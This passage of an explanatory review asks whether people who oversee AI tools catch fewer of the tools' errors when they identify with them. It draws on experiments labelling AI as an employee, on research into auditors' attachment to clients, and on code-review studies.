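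*Trusting Robots in Teams*, an experiment with 54 teams, supports the loyalty view's claim that identification comes before trust. The researchers had some teams assemble their own robots to make them identify with the machines, and these teams trusted their robots more. This is stronger evidence about cause than Oberhofer's, because the researchers manipulated identification instead of inferring the order from correlations between people's answers. But building a robot also teaches people how it works, and may make it feel like their property or their achievement. Any of these could raise trust without a sense of belonging to the same group. Teams that trusted their robots more also performed better, a reminder that trusting a good machine is often right.

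Identifying with an AI could make overseers trust it more, and that trust could in turn strengthen the identification. A survey of overseers could not separate the two effects. Suppose trust has a correlation of 0.5 with identification and −0.4 with the catch rate. If identification raises trust, and trust lowers the catch rate, identification and the catch rate should have a correlation of 0.5 × −0.4, or −0.20. If trust instead causes both the identification and the missed errors, the expected correlation is also −0.20. In both cases, the correlation disappears once the researcher controls for trust.

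If identifying with an AI tool leads people to trust it, a hospital that stops calling the tool a teammate should see its radiologists catch more errors. If trust comes first and leads to identification, the change in wording would not affect how many errors they catch, and the hospital would do better to show its staff the tool's misses. Only an experiment that changes how much people identify with the tool and then counts the errors they catch can show which comes first.

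### Calling the AI an employee and counting the errors

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. Of these, 23% said their organisation already lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts, and 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate.

The researchers then gave managers up to 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets and the others reviewed job descriptions. Managers in the same field saw identical documents but read one of three explanations of who had drafted them: the manager using an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. The analysis covers 813 managers, of whom 713 submitted reviews.

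Managers caught about 41% of the errors when the drafts were labelled as the work of an AI tool. Labelling them as the work of an AI employee changed that rate by an estimated average of less than half a percentage point. The employee label lowered the catch rate only among managers whose own organisations already put AI agents on the organisation chart. These managers caught 37% of the errors with the tool label and about 7 percentage points fewer with the employee label. Among everyone else, the employee label if anything raised the catch rate slightly.

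Wiles and colleagues argue that "AI employee" is an empty phrase in most firms but a real category in those that list AI on their organisational chart. This explanation is sensible and fits the idea that shallow labels have little effect until people have experience with them. The pattern did not recur when the researchers divided managers by their use of AI, their industry or the size of their firm. But the subgroup is small. If it included 23% of the managers who submitted reviews, each label had only about 55 of them. They also tended to work in larger firms, hold less senior posts and use AI more than other managers. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection as a main outcome but does not mention dividing managers by whether AI is on their firm's organisational chart. A separate analysis plan, which is not public, may do so.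 The result is promising but tentative until someone replicates it.

BCG, the consulting firm whose research institute employs Wiles's co-authors, has already repeated this finding without its qualification. It summarises *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) as finding that managers identified 18% fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee. The summary cites a study of more than 1,200 managers but does not mention that the average effect was nil.

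Even if the subgroup result is real, it doesn't look much like loyalty. Loyalty should mainly make overseers more reluctant to flag, so they would flag less often but with higher precision, the share of flags that land on real errors. Of the hypothetical overseers described earlier, A had a precision of 60%, B, who had become reluctant to flag, had 73%, and C, who had stopped looking carefully, had 50%. The managers' precision also fell, like C's, by about 8 points from 70%. This drop is less certain than the drop in errors caught, but it suggests careless reading more than leniency.

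The AI employee label also made managers more likely to want a second opinion. The researchers offered them another reviewer, on terms that left anyone who had already caught more than half of the errors worse off for asking. In the subgroup, half of those with the tool label asked for one, and the AI employee label raised this by 22 percentage points. Someone who saw ALEX-3 as a fellow member should have felt less need for another reviewer. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that Wiles does not think managers simply trusted the AI more. She thinks people read carefully what will go out under their own name, and assume that their organisation wouldn't have assigned them a bad employee.

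When asked who was accountable for the documents, managers in the subgroup assigned themselves about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility if the AI was labeled an employee, and assigned the AI about 8 points more. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* describes a manager whose firm has an agent named Kevin. When something goes wrong, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake. An overseer who identified with Kevin would be expected to feel that the mistake was partly her own, so blaming Kevin is not a sign of loyalty to the agent.

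The results for the human employee also fit the loyalty view poorly. If people are lenient with teammates, managers should have been at least as lenient with Alex as with ALEX-3. In the subgroup, managers caught slightly more errors when they thought Alex had written the drafts, although the difference was not reliable.

The three accounts also differed in more than the label. The manager had "recently started using" the AI tool, while ALEX-3 had been a direct report for six months. Lasting six months in the job suggests a decent record, so a manager could have expected fewer errors from ALEX-3. The manager also counted as the writer of the drafts when the AI was described as a tool, but as the reviewer of someone else's work when it was described as an employee. This may change how people check, regardless of how they feel about the AI.

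Teammate language can also make people more cautious. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) reports that the designers and developers interviewed became hesitant when a language model began to seem like a collaborator, because, as one put it, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". Some delayed or restricted their use of systems that were technically capable. They were deciding whether to use an AI at all, whereas Wiles's managers had a finished document in front of them and limited time. The same uncertainty about who is responsible could plausibly make people wary at the start of a project and lax at the end.

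People who talk about an AI as a teammate don't necessarily think highly of it. In *Out of sync* (2026), a five-week study of students working with AI agents, students with a supportive agent used more teammate words in their spoken reflections than those with an agent built to help with the thinking, but rated their agent as less helpful. The difference in teammate words was large, at 1.09 standard deviations, but very uncertain, and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.07 to 2.12. The radiologist's use of "we" may therefore be a poor indicator of how readily she accepts the tool's answers.

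None of these studies measured both how strongly people identified with an AI and how many of its errors they caught. A study that does both may exist, but none has been found. *An Identity Approach to Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Shan and Yang, 2026) describes a planned trial that will manipulate group membership directly, for example by pairing Democrats with an AI model that leans Democratic or Republican. Its 600 participants will divide tasks between human and AI workers but will not check the results.

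The closest available evidence concerns attitudes toward AI rather than identification with it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had people correct an AI's suggestions in an annotation task, and found that sceptics of AI detected errors better, while people who favoured automation relied on the suggestions too much. The sceptics were also more accurate overall, so they were not merely rejecting everything. But the study did not assign people their attitudes, and people who are wary of AI may be more careful in general. Someone can also doubt AI as a whole and still be fond of one particular system.

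## What auditors show about identifying with the party being checked

Since the early 2000s, accounting researchers have been asking nearly the same question about people, namely whether auditors who identify with a company go easier on it. An auditor examines a company's accounts, or the procedures meant to keep them accurate, and tells others whether to rely on them. Like the radiologist, she is a trained professional with a duty to object. She may check the same company's work for ten years, which gives an attachment far longer to form than a session with a robot does.

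It is hard to prevent this attachment without also losing useful knowledge. In 2000 the Independence Standards Board, an American body, listed familiarity with the client among five threats to an auditor's independence. But auditors need to know a client well to audit it properly, as Bamber and Iyer (2007) point out in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*. Similarly, switching a radiologist to a new CT tool every six months would keep her from growing attached to one, but also from learning where it tends to fail.

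### Giving way to the client

Bamber and Iyer surveyed 252 practising auditors. Those who identified more with a client were more likely to give way to it on a disputed accounting question. More experienced auditors, and those who identified more with their profession, were less likely to do so.

In *Auditors' identification with their clients*, Svanberg and Öhman (2015) repeated the survey in Sweden, at firms outside the four largest. They sent questionnaires to 600 auditors and got 141 complete answers. Again, auditors who identified more with a client were more likely to accept its accounting. They were also more likely to admit to cutting corners, such as skimming a client's documents or signing off work too early. Skimming was the most common of these lapses, though on average auditors said they seldom did it (Öhman and Svanberg, 2015, *Påverkar en identifiering med klienterna revisorers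 oberoende?*, a summary in Swedish).

The link between identification and skimming matters because most research on identification starts after someone has already seen the problem, whereas an auditor who skims isn't looking carefully enough to find it. However, the auditors reported both their own attachment and their own lapses, and those willing to admit to one may simply be more willing to admit to the other.

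The Swedish auditors had worked for their largest client for ten years on average, and those who had served a client longer identified with it more. They did not identify more with their more important clients, which is some evidence that the attachment was not just dependence on a large fee. But long service also gives an auditor more evidence of how reliable a client is, so some of what looks like favouritism may be trust the client has earned.

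Identifying with a client may also affect how auditors raise a problem they have found. Svanberg, Öhman and Neidermeyer (2018), in *Client-identified auditor's initial negotiation tactics*, asked 152 experienced audit partners how they would negotiate if their largest client's accounts needed adjusting. Partners who identified more with the client were more likely to say they would open by conceding or compromising. The equivalent for a radiologist would be noticing a bleed but reporting it as a "possible artefact".

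### Bauer's experiments

A survey cannot establish that attachment to a client makes auditors give in to it, because giving in might also cause the attachment. An auditor who has gone along with a client for ten years might come to feel attached to it, if only to think better of herself. Tim Bauer therefore ran an experiment that varied how attached experienced auditors felt to a client.

Bauer's 2011 doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, reports two experiments. The first used an ambiguous accounting question. Auditors who identified more strongly with the client agreed with it more, but only when Bauer had not made their professional identity more salient. How strongly they identified with the profession made no detectable difference, even when that identity was salient. The second experiment used an unambiguous question and did not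 manipulate professional identity. Its results were inconclusive.

The later article, *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience* (Bauer, 2015), also reports two experiments, in which auditor and client had no history. Auditors who shared the client's values agreed more with its preferred accounting treatment unless their professional identity was salient. The article adds that making this identity salient increased professional scepticism, an auditor's readiness to question what they are told. Its abstract doesn't mention an unambiguous task or the null result for the strength of professional identity, so the findings look simpler there than in the thesis.

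On the loyalty view, identification does most harm when an error is ambiguous. An inconclusive result on a clear question fits that prediction but does not confirm it, since the study could have missed a moderate effect. *The internal audit function as an auditor persuasion tactic* (Gooden-Sanderson, 2014) offers a better comparison because it varied ambiguity within a single experiment. Accounting professionals took the role of a company's managers and responded to an outside auditor's finding that the company had a serious weakness. They identified more with the company's own auditors than with outside ones. They accepted an ambiguous finding more readily if the outside auditor had relied on the company's own auditors, but this advantage disappeared, and may have reversed, when the finding was clearer.

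Her participants were deciding whether to accept criticism, whereas an overseer decides whether to make it. They also found the test results more credible when the company's auditors had taken part, but this could be as much because those auditors knew the company as because they belonged to it. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if the loyalty view were right.

Bauer's later experiments also suggest that attachment can form quickly. A hospital that rotates its radiologists between tools to prevent attachment might gain little if a vendor can create it by appealing to values the radiologists already hold. But an auditor may share a client's values without identifying with the client. If both believe in cautious accounting, she may agree with the client's cautious treatment on its merits.

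### Internal and external auditors

The evidence so far concerns external auditors. Companies hire them from outside, but their objectives come mainly from statute, according to the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association. Internal auditors are part of the company they check and serve its management and board. Both assess internal controls, procedures meant to prevent or catch errors, such as requiring two signatures on a large payment.

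An experiment by Chad Stefaniak, Richard Houston and Robert Cornell, published in 2012, compared how external and internal auditors judged a problem with a company's controls. The company's management preferred a mild assessment, and the researchers measured leniency by how much the auditors supported it. *Social Identification and Differences in External and Internal Auditor Objectivity* (Stefaniak and Cornell, 2011) summarises the result for practitioners. External auditors who identified more with the client were more lenient, as in Bamber and Iyer's survey, but internal auditors who identified more with their employer were stricter.

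Internal auditors also identified with the company more than external auditors did, yet the researchers found some evidence that internal auditors were less lenient. Attachment may therefore not always produce leniency.

The evidence for that overall difference is weaker than the evidence for the opposite effects of identification. *An Understanding of the Differences between Internal and External Auditors* (Burt, 2014) at one point describes the experiment as finding no overall difference between the groups. It also cites a study of company records by Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham, in which internal auditors typically rated weaknesses as less severe than external auditors did. One possible reason the records differ from the experiment is that an internal auditor in a real company may know about a second control that makes the first one's failure less serious.

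The same feeling may have opposite effects because a severe rating has different consequences for each group. If a company has not repaired a "material weakness", the most serious kind, by the end of the year, its external auditor must publish an adverse opinion. Gooden-Sanderson cites research that links such opinions to lower share prices and higher turnover among managers. An external auditor who is fond of the client therefore hurts it by being strict. An internal auditor who finds the same weakness in March gives her company nine months to fix it. By this reasoning, a radiologist who identifies with the hospital will be stricter with the CT tool if her flags lead to a quiet repair than if they go into a public incident report.

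The two groups may also picture the company differently. An external auditor deals largely with the executives whose figures she is checking, so taking the client's side tends to mean taking theirs. An employee can more easily think of the company as something that outlasts its present managers and may need protecting from them. For an AI overseer, the effect of attachment would then depend largely on whom she associates with the tool. It should make her lenient if she thinks of the friendly salesman who trained her, but careful if she thinks of the patients whose scans it processes.

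Companies also employ internal auditors to find weaknesses, so an auditor devoted to her company can show it by being thorough. An external auditor's duty is to investors and the public, who may not want what the client wants. If attachment makes internal auditors stricter for this reason, it would make radiologists stricter only in a department that admires finding the tool's errors.

These auditors were not randomly assigned to careers inside or outside a company, so conscientiousness may explain both why some employees care about their employer and why they grade its controls strictly. If so, increasing an overseer's attachment would not change the share of errors she catches.

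The first three explanations fit the earlier flagging rule, in which E is the discomfort of exposing an error and G is what the overseer suffers if the error gets through. Identification would mainly raise E for an external auditor and G for an internal one. But internal auditors identify with the company, not with the two-signature rule they are testing. Their strictness is therefore evidence about a radiologist who identifies with her hospital, but little evidence about one who identifies with the CT tool. The second radiologist is more like an external auditor who identifies with the people whose work she checks.

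### Commitment to the client

An auditor can be committed to a client, in the sense of feeling responsible for it and dedicated to it, without identifying with it. Herda and Lavelle (2015) measured both in *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting*, distinguishing them much as Ashforth and colleagues do for employees. Identification was associated with lower objectivity, and commitment with higher objectivity.

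An auditor who is committed to a client may object to errors in its accounts because she thinks the client deserves to hear about them, while one who identifies with the client feels that the bad news is partly about herself. The two attitudes might look similar to an outsider.

Applied to AI, the result suggests asking radiologists to take responsibility for how well the tool works without encouraging them to call it a teammate. For example, a department could put one radiologist in charge of tracking the tool's misses. Nobody appears to have tested how this affects errors. Herda and Lavelle's finding is also an association, and it applies mainly to audits of private companies, whose stakeholders may want different things from the scattered shareholders of a listed firm.

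### Professional identity as a remedy

If auditors misjudge because they are identifying with the client when they decide, reminding them of their professional identity should help. Bauer's results support this. Burt describes an earlier experiment by Ronald King that similarly found that communicating with a company's management biased auditors in its favour, but the bias disappeared when they interacted with fellow auditors before deciding.

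In the second study in his thesis, Burt tried a written reminder of professional ethics. About half of the 83 internal auditors he recruited read a summary of the Institute of Internal Auditors' code of ethics and confirmed that they followed it or a similar one, while the rest read an unrelated news article. All then listed three reasons why their employer was a good place to work, to bring their identity as employees to mind. Next they imagined that interviews with staff had revealed four control weaknesses, either in their own organisation or in a company it had just acquired, and rated the severity of each on a seven-point scale. The table shows how far each group's average rating was above or below the average for the same four weaknesses.

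| Organisation being assessed | Read the code of ethics | Read the news article |
|---|---|---|
| Own organisation | +0.33 | −0.27 |
| Newly acquired company | −0.08 | +0.03 |

Thirty-four external auditors who rated the same weaknesses at a client averaged −0.01. Without the code, internal auditors were more lenient towards their own organisation than towards the acquired one, but with the code they were stricter towards their own. Burt had expected the code only to reduce the leniency, and the reversal surprised him.

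The leniency may not have been real. The gap without the code was 0.30 points, with a standard error of about 0.25 when calculated from one average per auditor. Burt's test gave a one-tailed p-value of 0.042, which missed the cut-off of 0.025 he had set to account for several comparisons. The effect of the code on people assessing their own organisation is more convincing, at 0.60 points with a standard error of about 0.21.

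It is less clear that identification contributed much to this result. Burt asked the internal auditors to pick a pair of overlapping circles to represent themselves and the organisation. Those assessing their own employer averaged 4.6 out of 7 and the others 4.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups did differ in how much they knew about the organisation. Auditors who had just confirmed in writing that they follow a code of ethics could also have guessed that the researcher wanted them to be strict.

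Burt and Libby (2021) report the same pattern in *Organizational identity, professional identity salience and internal auditors’ assessments*. Libby supervised the thesis, and the article seems to be its published version, so it should not count as a replication.

Neither Bauer's disputed accounting question nor Burt's severity scale has an independent record of who was right. The code may have helped auditors see the weaknesses more accurately, or it may just have made them harsher. Burt wonders whether it made them too conservative. For the radiologist, the first effect would correspond to higher sensitivity and the second to a lower threshold for flagging.

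The reminder could also make the next person who checks the work less careful. Burt told some of the external auditors in his study that the company's internal auditors followed the code. Their willingness to rely on an internal auditor's assessment averaged 4.9 out of 7, compared with 3.8 among those who had not been told. If a hospital announces its radiologists' professional pledge, senior staff might check the radiologists' reports less.

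The evidence that a strong professional identity protects auditors is weaker. Bamber and Iyer found that it did, but Svanberg and Öhman found no relation between its strength and either accepting a client's accounting or cutting corners. Its strength also made no difference in Bauer's thesis, even though he made the identity salient. That weakens the argument that a strong identity matters only when something makes it salient, which a postal questionnaire doesn't measure. Perhaps reminding auditors of their profession works however strongly they identify with it, because it brings to mind what their job requires. That would be good news for hospitals, since reminding staff is easier than strengthening their professional identity, but social identity theory would then explain less of the effect.

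Commitment to the profession may matter more once an auditor has formed a doubt. Ortegren, Downen and Kim (2022), in *Linking skeptical judgment with skeptical action*, studied senior auditors at the largest accounting firms. They measured sceptical judgement by asking, among other things, how likely the accounts were to be wrong and how reliable the client's explanations were. They measured sceptical action by asking whether the auditors would propose a correction, and how large it would be. Auditors who identified more with the client showed less sceptical judgement, while commitment to the profession strengthened the link between judgement and action. If overseers are similar, a radiologist's attachment to an AI tool would affect whether she thinks it missed a bleed, and her professional commitment would affect whether she acts on that belief. Reminding her of her duty might then not help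 if she has already dismissed her doubt.

Another approach is to encourage identification with whatever the check is meant to protect. In *The effect of ESG identification on professional skepticism in ESG audits* (2026), participants who identified strongly with environmental, social and governance (ESG) causes were more sceptical in a task auditing companies' ESG claims than those who identified weakly. Telling participants about this effect, an idea taken from a policymakers' proposal, narrowed the gap somewhat, mainly because the strong identifiers became less sceptical. If a hospital warns the radiologists who care most about patients that this concern may bias their judgement, they could therefore check less carefully.

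Reminding people of their professional identity may also make them see an AI tool as a rival. Yamoah (2026) attributes experienced auditors' aversion to AI advice to a threat to their professional identity, and cites a survey by the software company Caseware in which 88% of auditors believed that AI tools risk undermining professional judgement. An audit client does not threaten to take over the auditor's expertise. A radiologist reminded of her professional identity might overrule an AI tool more often, both when it is right and when it is wrong.

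### Where an AI differs from an audit client

Clients pay external auditors and can openly use this to put pressure on them. In an experiment by Christopher Koch and Steven Salterio, described by the Smith School of Business at Queen's University, the client's managers told some auditors that they should waive any further changes to the accounts, and that keeping the audit depended on the success of the company's merger talks. Salterio told Newswise that the "trick" to customer relationship management is identification with the customer. An auditor in this position has a financial reason to adopt the client's view, and identifying with the client may partly be a comfortable way of doing so. A CT tool cannot dismiss the radiologist, but a bonus that depended on its output would give her a similar reason to agree with it.

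More scepticism than a client expects can also irritate the client and damage cooperation, according to the American Accounting Association's *Can Being Too Skeptical Hurt Auditor–Client Relationships?*. Research described by the University of Florida (2025) found that young auditors notice uncooperative behaviour and suspect something is wrong, but are anxious about following up. In an experiment, client managers who were deliberately misreporting were more likely to be uncooperative, and they correctly expected this to discourage scrutiny. These auditors fail to report what they notice even without being fond of the client. A CT tool does not take offence, so an overseer should find it easier to contradict than a client, unless doing so offends a head of department who championed the tool.

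A client's managers can also influence an auditor in ways other than through identification. In *The relationship between transformational client leadership and auditor objectivity*, Svanberg, Öhman and Neidermeyer (2017) report that, among 198 auditors in Sweden, those who saw more transformational (roughly, inspiring) leadership in a client were less objective. Identification explained only part of this link, and the rest of the influence has no obvious counterpart in software.

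Helping to plan work can also make auditors rely on it more, and this influence carries over to AI more easily than a sense of belonging does. In an experiment by Byron Pike and colleagues, published in 2016, 107 experienced external auditors judged how much to rely on a client's internal auditors. Those who had helped to draw up the internal audit plan relied on the work more and redid less of it. They still relied on it more after learning of a problem that the company's controls should have prevented. A radiologist who helped to configure the CT tool might be just as slow to lose confidence in it, because she thinks well of her own contribution.

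The largest difference is in what the studies count. An auditor who accepts a client's treatment of an ambiguous transaction may be right, so agreement can't be counted as a missed error. The experiments on control weaknesses also told auditors about the problem and asked how bad it was, whereas the radiologist has to find the bleed. These experiments are therefore evidence about how auditors judge and report problems. The only evidence here about how carefully they look for them is the admissions of skimming in Sweden. None of these studies can be used to calculate a catch rate, let alone d′ or c.

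What researchers measure can even change the direction of the result. Aschauer, Fink and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and Professional Skepticism in the Relationship between Auditors and Clients*, surveyed 233 real pairs of auditors and client executives in Germany. The more an auditor trusted the client, the more sceptical the client thought the auditor was. Auditors rated the trust and clients rated the scepticism, so the link cannot come from one person's style of answering. The researchers call this trust "identification-based" and argue that regulators should leave room for it.

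But their questionnaire measured whether auditors thought the client well-meaning and honest, which they could think without feeling at one with the client. The scepticism scale covers traits such as a questioning mind, self-esteem and an understanding of other people. A client who gets on well with an auditor may rate her highly on all of these, whether or not she would notice a false invoice.

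## How a reviewer's position differs from a worker's

Auditors check accounts that somebody else prepared, so research on auditing is about reviewers. Many people who oversee AI are instead workers, whose output somebody else may then review. The worker and the reviewer look at the same output but may be attached to different things.

Software teams often have both workers and reviewers. In *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, Camargo (2026) imagines a developer who asks a language model to add a feature. The model writes a division by zero, she approves the change after a careless look, and later a student cannot enrol. Now suppose the error is harder to see because the new line divides by the number of places left on a course, so it works until the course is full. Suppose also that a colleague must approve her pull request (a proposed change to shared code) before it goes live. Either of them could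 catch the error.

| | Developer (worker) | Colleague (reviewer) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose output is it? | Hers, though she may feel that only part of it is | The developer's |
| Whose result depends on it? | Hers, through her deadline and appraisal | Not his, unless he has to maintain the code |
| What must the overseer answer for? | A feature that works | A proper review |
| Which professional norm applies? | Deliver working code on time | Look for faults |
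| How much did the overseer see being made? | The requests, failed attempts and tests | A finished change and a description of it |

If loyalty to an AI tool makes people miss its errors, the developer is more likely than the reviewer to miss the error. She works with the assistant all day and chose which of its suggestions to keep. The reviewer may never have used it, and if he is lenient, it is probably because he likes the developer.

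On the scrutiny view, both the worker and the reviewer may have reasons to be strict. She will be embarrassed if enrolment fails, and he will be embarrassed if their team becomes known for broken releases. His job is to find faults, so he can show loyalty to the team by finding them, as internal auditors may do for their employers.

On the reliance view, catching errors depends on what the developer and the reviewer each know and how long checking takes them. The developer may remember that nobody tested a full course, but she also saw the assistant's version before thinking of her own. The reviewer comes to the code fresh, but has to work out what it is for.

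Finding that reviewers caught more errors than developers would not favour any of the views, because the roles differ in many ways at once. Wiles and colleagues came close to such a comparison when they relabelled an AI tool as an AI employee. The new label turned managers from writers into reviewers and made almost no difference on average.

### When a tool feels like part of oneself

A developer can be attached to her coding assistant without regarding it as a teammate. Carter and Grover introduced the term IT identity for this kind of attachment in 2015. Mirbabaie, Brünker and colleagues (2022) quote their definition in *The rise of artificial intelligence* as the extent to which a person sees using an information technology as "integral to his or her sense of self". IT identity is a material identity, which people confirm by mastering an object rather than by belonging to a group.

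IT identity might make an overseer better or worse at catching errors. A developer who prides herself on mastering her assistant may know that it often fails to account for full courses. But she may also come to feel that its suggestions are her own ideas, and be slower to question them. She may have both kinds of attachment. Mirbabaie and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who identified with their team members, including virtual ones, were also more likely to see the technology as part of themselves.

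For *Beyond the prompt*, Godinho, Oliveira and Neves (2026) surveyed 312 active ChatGPT users. They divided IT identity into attachment to the technology ("emotional energy"), dependence on it, and the degree to which people see themselves in it ("relatedness"). Regular users tended to have a stronger IT identity, which was linked, through the way they used ChatGPT, to better performance and social well-being. The researchers did not measure how many of ChatGPT's mistakes users caught.

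The dependence component of IT identity complicates this question. A developer who can no longer finish a feature alone depends on her assistant even if she resents it, and the reliance view already predicts that she will miss its errors. If people with a strong IT identity caught a smaller share of errors, researchers would still need to find out which component was responsible.

### Less to defend, or less reason to check

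Workers often feel that AI-assisted output is only partly theirs. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes an experiment in which about 270 professionals did writing tasks like those in their jobs. Some wrote unaided, some used AI to develop their own ideas, and some copied and pasted its answers. Copying reduced their sense of ownership by nearly 20% compared with writing unaided, while using AI to develop their own ideas made little difference.

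The gap can be larger among programmers. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT considered 44.6% of the code they submitted their own, compared with 80.8% for students who worked without AI. *Whose Code Is It?* (Seo, Deldari and Mentis, 2026) varied how much of the work a coding assistant did. The more the assistant did, the less participants felt that the code was theirs. They also felt less responsible for the code when the assistant did more than a minimal share of the work, but they remained equally willing to accept accountability for systems in real use.

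Lower ownership could leave a worker with less to defend, which should help her admit an error, or it could give her less reason to check. Under the flagging rule, F/(F + H + G − E), the outcome depends on how ownership was affecting her before it fell. Ownership plausibly increases both G, what she suffers if an error gets through, and E, the discomfort of exposing one. The table keeps F at 1 and H at 4, as before, and shows what happens if her sense of ownership falls by half, and G and E fall by half with it.

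| Developer | G | E | Flags above | After G and E fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly dreads a failure | 5 | 3 | 14% | 17% |
| Mainly dreads exposing a mistake | 1 | 4 | 50% | 29% |
| Feels no ownership | 0 | 0 | 20% | 20% |

When ownership drops, both attached developers move towards a detached person's 20% threshold for flagging. The one who dreads a failure becomes slightly laxer, and the one who dreads exposing a mistake becomes much stricter. We therefore can't predict how a drop in ownership will change the catch rate unless we know which kind of developer is more common.

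The rule applies only to doubts she already has. Whether she looks for errors at all may depend more on how good the output seems to her. In the Penn State experiment, professionals who copied the AI's answers felt less ownership, but their enjoyment of the task and satisfaction with the result rose by up to 29%. Someone who is pleased with a text has little reason to reread it. Copying also made people nearly 10% less confident in their own ability, and this lasted after they went back to writing unaided. The heart-sound experiment suggests that such a loss of confidence can lead people to accept an AI's wrong answers. But the Penn State experiment included no planted errors, so it is unclear whether the copiers would have missed more.

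### Answering for the result

If Seo and colleagues are right that accountability persists when the sense of ownership falls, it might keep the developer checking code that doesn't feel like hers. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) divides accountability into who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. The developer answers to her manager for a feature that works, while the reviewer answers for having done a review. If enrolment fails, it is hard to tell whether he read the line carefully or skimmed it.

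Research on accountability and automation began in aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task. Half had an automated aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering its danger zone, but failed to announce six of them. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.2. Yet the students with the aid underestimated its reliability, believing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Similarly, a reviewer could say that he doesn't much trust AI-written code and still not read it.

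Making people accountable has had mixed effects on such errors. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told airline pilots in a simulated cockpit that they would have to account for their performance, it made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more conscientious. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), however, found that participants made fewer errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Perhaps professional pilots already expect to answer for their flying, so the instruction added little. Lerner (2003) reviews research on accountability more generally and finds that it can reduce bias, have no effect or make bias worse, depending on conditions.

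The reviewer's incentives depend largely on what his manager asks about. If she asks why enrolment failed, he has a reason to test a full course next time, but questions about why so many pull requests are waiting give him a reason to approve them.

The developer and the reviewer can also each leave the checking to the other. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) describes four practitioners who all hold the human responsible for AI-written code. One of them, Willison, complains about junior engineers who give their colleagues huge, untested changes and expect the reviewers to deal with the problems.

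The formula for the best threshold can be used to roughly estimate the damage. Suppose that one in five of the assistant's outputs is wrong, and that the developer, like the hypothetical overseer A, catches 60% of these errors and fixes them. Then 8% of what she submits is wrong. Suppose also that the reviewer has A's sensitivity, thinks a missed error is four times as bad as a false alarm, and sets the best threshold for the error rate he expects. If he expects her to have checked and she hasn't, he sets his threshold for an error rate of 8% when the actual rate is 20%.

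| Developer | Error rate the reviewer expects | True error rate | Errors the reviewer catches | Outputs released with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 8% | 8% | 53% | 3.8% |
| Doesn't check, and he doesn't know | 8% | 20% | 53% | 9.4% |
| Doesn't check, and he knows | 20% | 20% | 78% | 4.4% |

When he wrongly believes that she checked, more than twice as many errors get out as when he knows that she did not. This can happen even if neither of them feels any loyalty to the assistant or to the other. If anything, the first row understates how many errors get out, because it is based on the assumption that the errors she overlooked are no harder for him to see than the rest.

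### Reviewing a colleague's work

The pull request has the developer's name on it, so the reviewer is more likely to feel loyal to her than to the assistant. In auditing, Asare and McDaniel (1996) examined how a reviewer's familiarity with the person who prepared the work, and the complexity of the task, affect the review. Tan and Jamal (2001) reported that average audit managers rated the work of highly regarded subordinates more favourably when they knew who had done it, while outstanding managers did not.

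Criticising a colleague also has social downsides. For *Engagement in Code Review*, Alami et al. (2025) interviewed 20 software engineers, who described managing their feelings about colleagues' criticism and then negotiating over what to change. One said comments could get harsher depending on how healthy the relationship was. Reviewers may therefore be gentler with people they get on with. Much of this social side disappeared when a language model wrote the criticism.

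By contrast, the developer can correct the line before anyone else sees it. The reviewer's E may therefore be higher than hers even if he feels nothing for the assistant. Giving him a different assistant to review would not change that.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code. For each piece, they randomly varied whether the author appeared to be junior or senior and whether the author disclosed using AI. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author. But engineers rated the same code as better, and its author as more competent, if they thought the author was senior.

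The preference for senior authors looks like deference to rank rather than group loyalty, because it was no stronger among senior reviewers than junior ones. It also may not affect how many bugs reviewers catch. Three of the four pieces contained planted bugs, but the researchers counted comments rather than bugs found, and neither label changed the number of comments.

Of these engineers, 97.8% used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues compare their result with a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers who had not adopted AI gave lower competence ratings to engineers who used it, while reviewers who had adopted it did not. Adopters may see other AI users as "us", which would fit the loyalty view, or they may know from experience that competent people use AI.

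Knowing the developer also gives the reviewer useful information. If she always tests unusual cases, he can reasonably spend less time on them. But when an AI assistant wrote the code, he may be giving it the trust she earned with her own. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that reviewers can learn a human author's strengths and weaknesses, whereas a language model's are uneven.

Many reviewers seem to know this. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests written mainly by people and those written mainly by AI. About 65% initially trusted the AI-written ones less, and respondents put less weight on the author's track record when judging them. If they were still uncertain at the end of a review, 44% would block an AI's pull request, compared with 19% for a person's. Unclear ownership was also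 a more common reason to pause a review of AI-written code (29%) than of human-written code (15%).

Reviewers may not behave the way they say they do. Butler and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which every participant looked at the author's picture, though only 2% said they had. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) mentions eye-tracking evidence that reviewers look less at AI-generated code, which is hard to reconcile with the extra caution Rahman's respondents describe.

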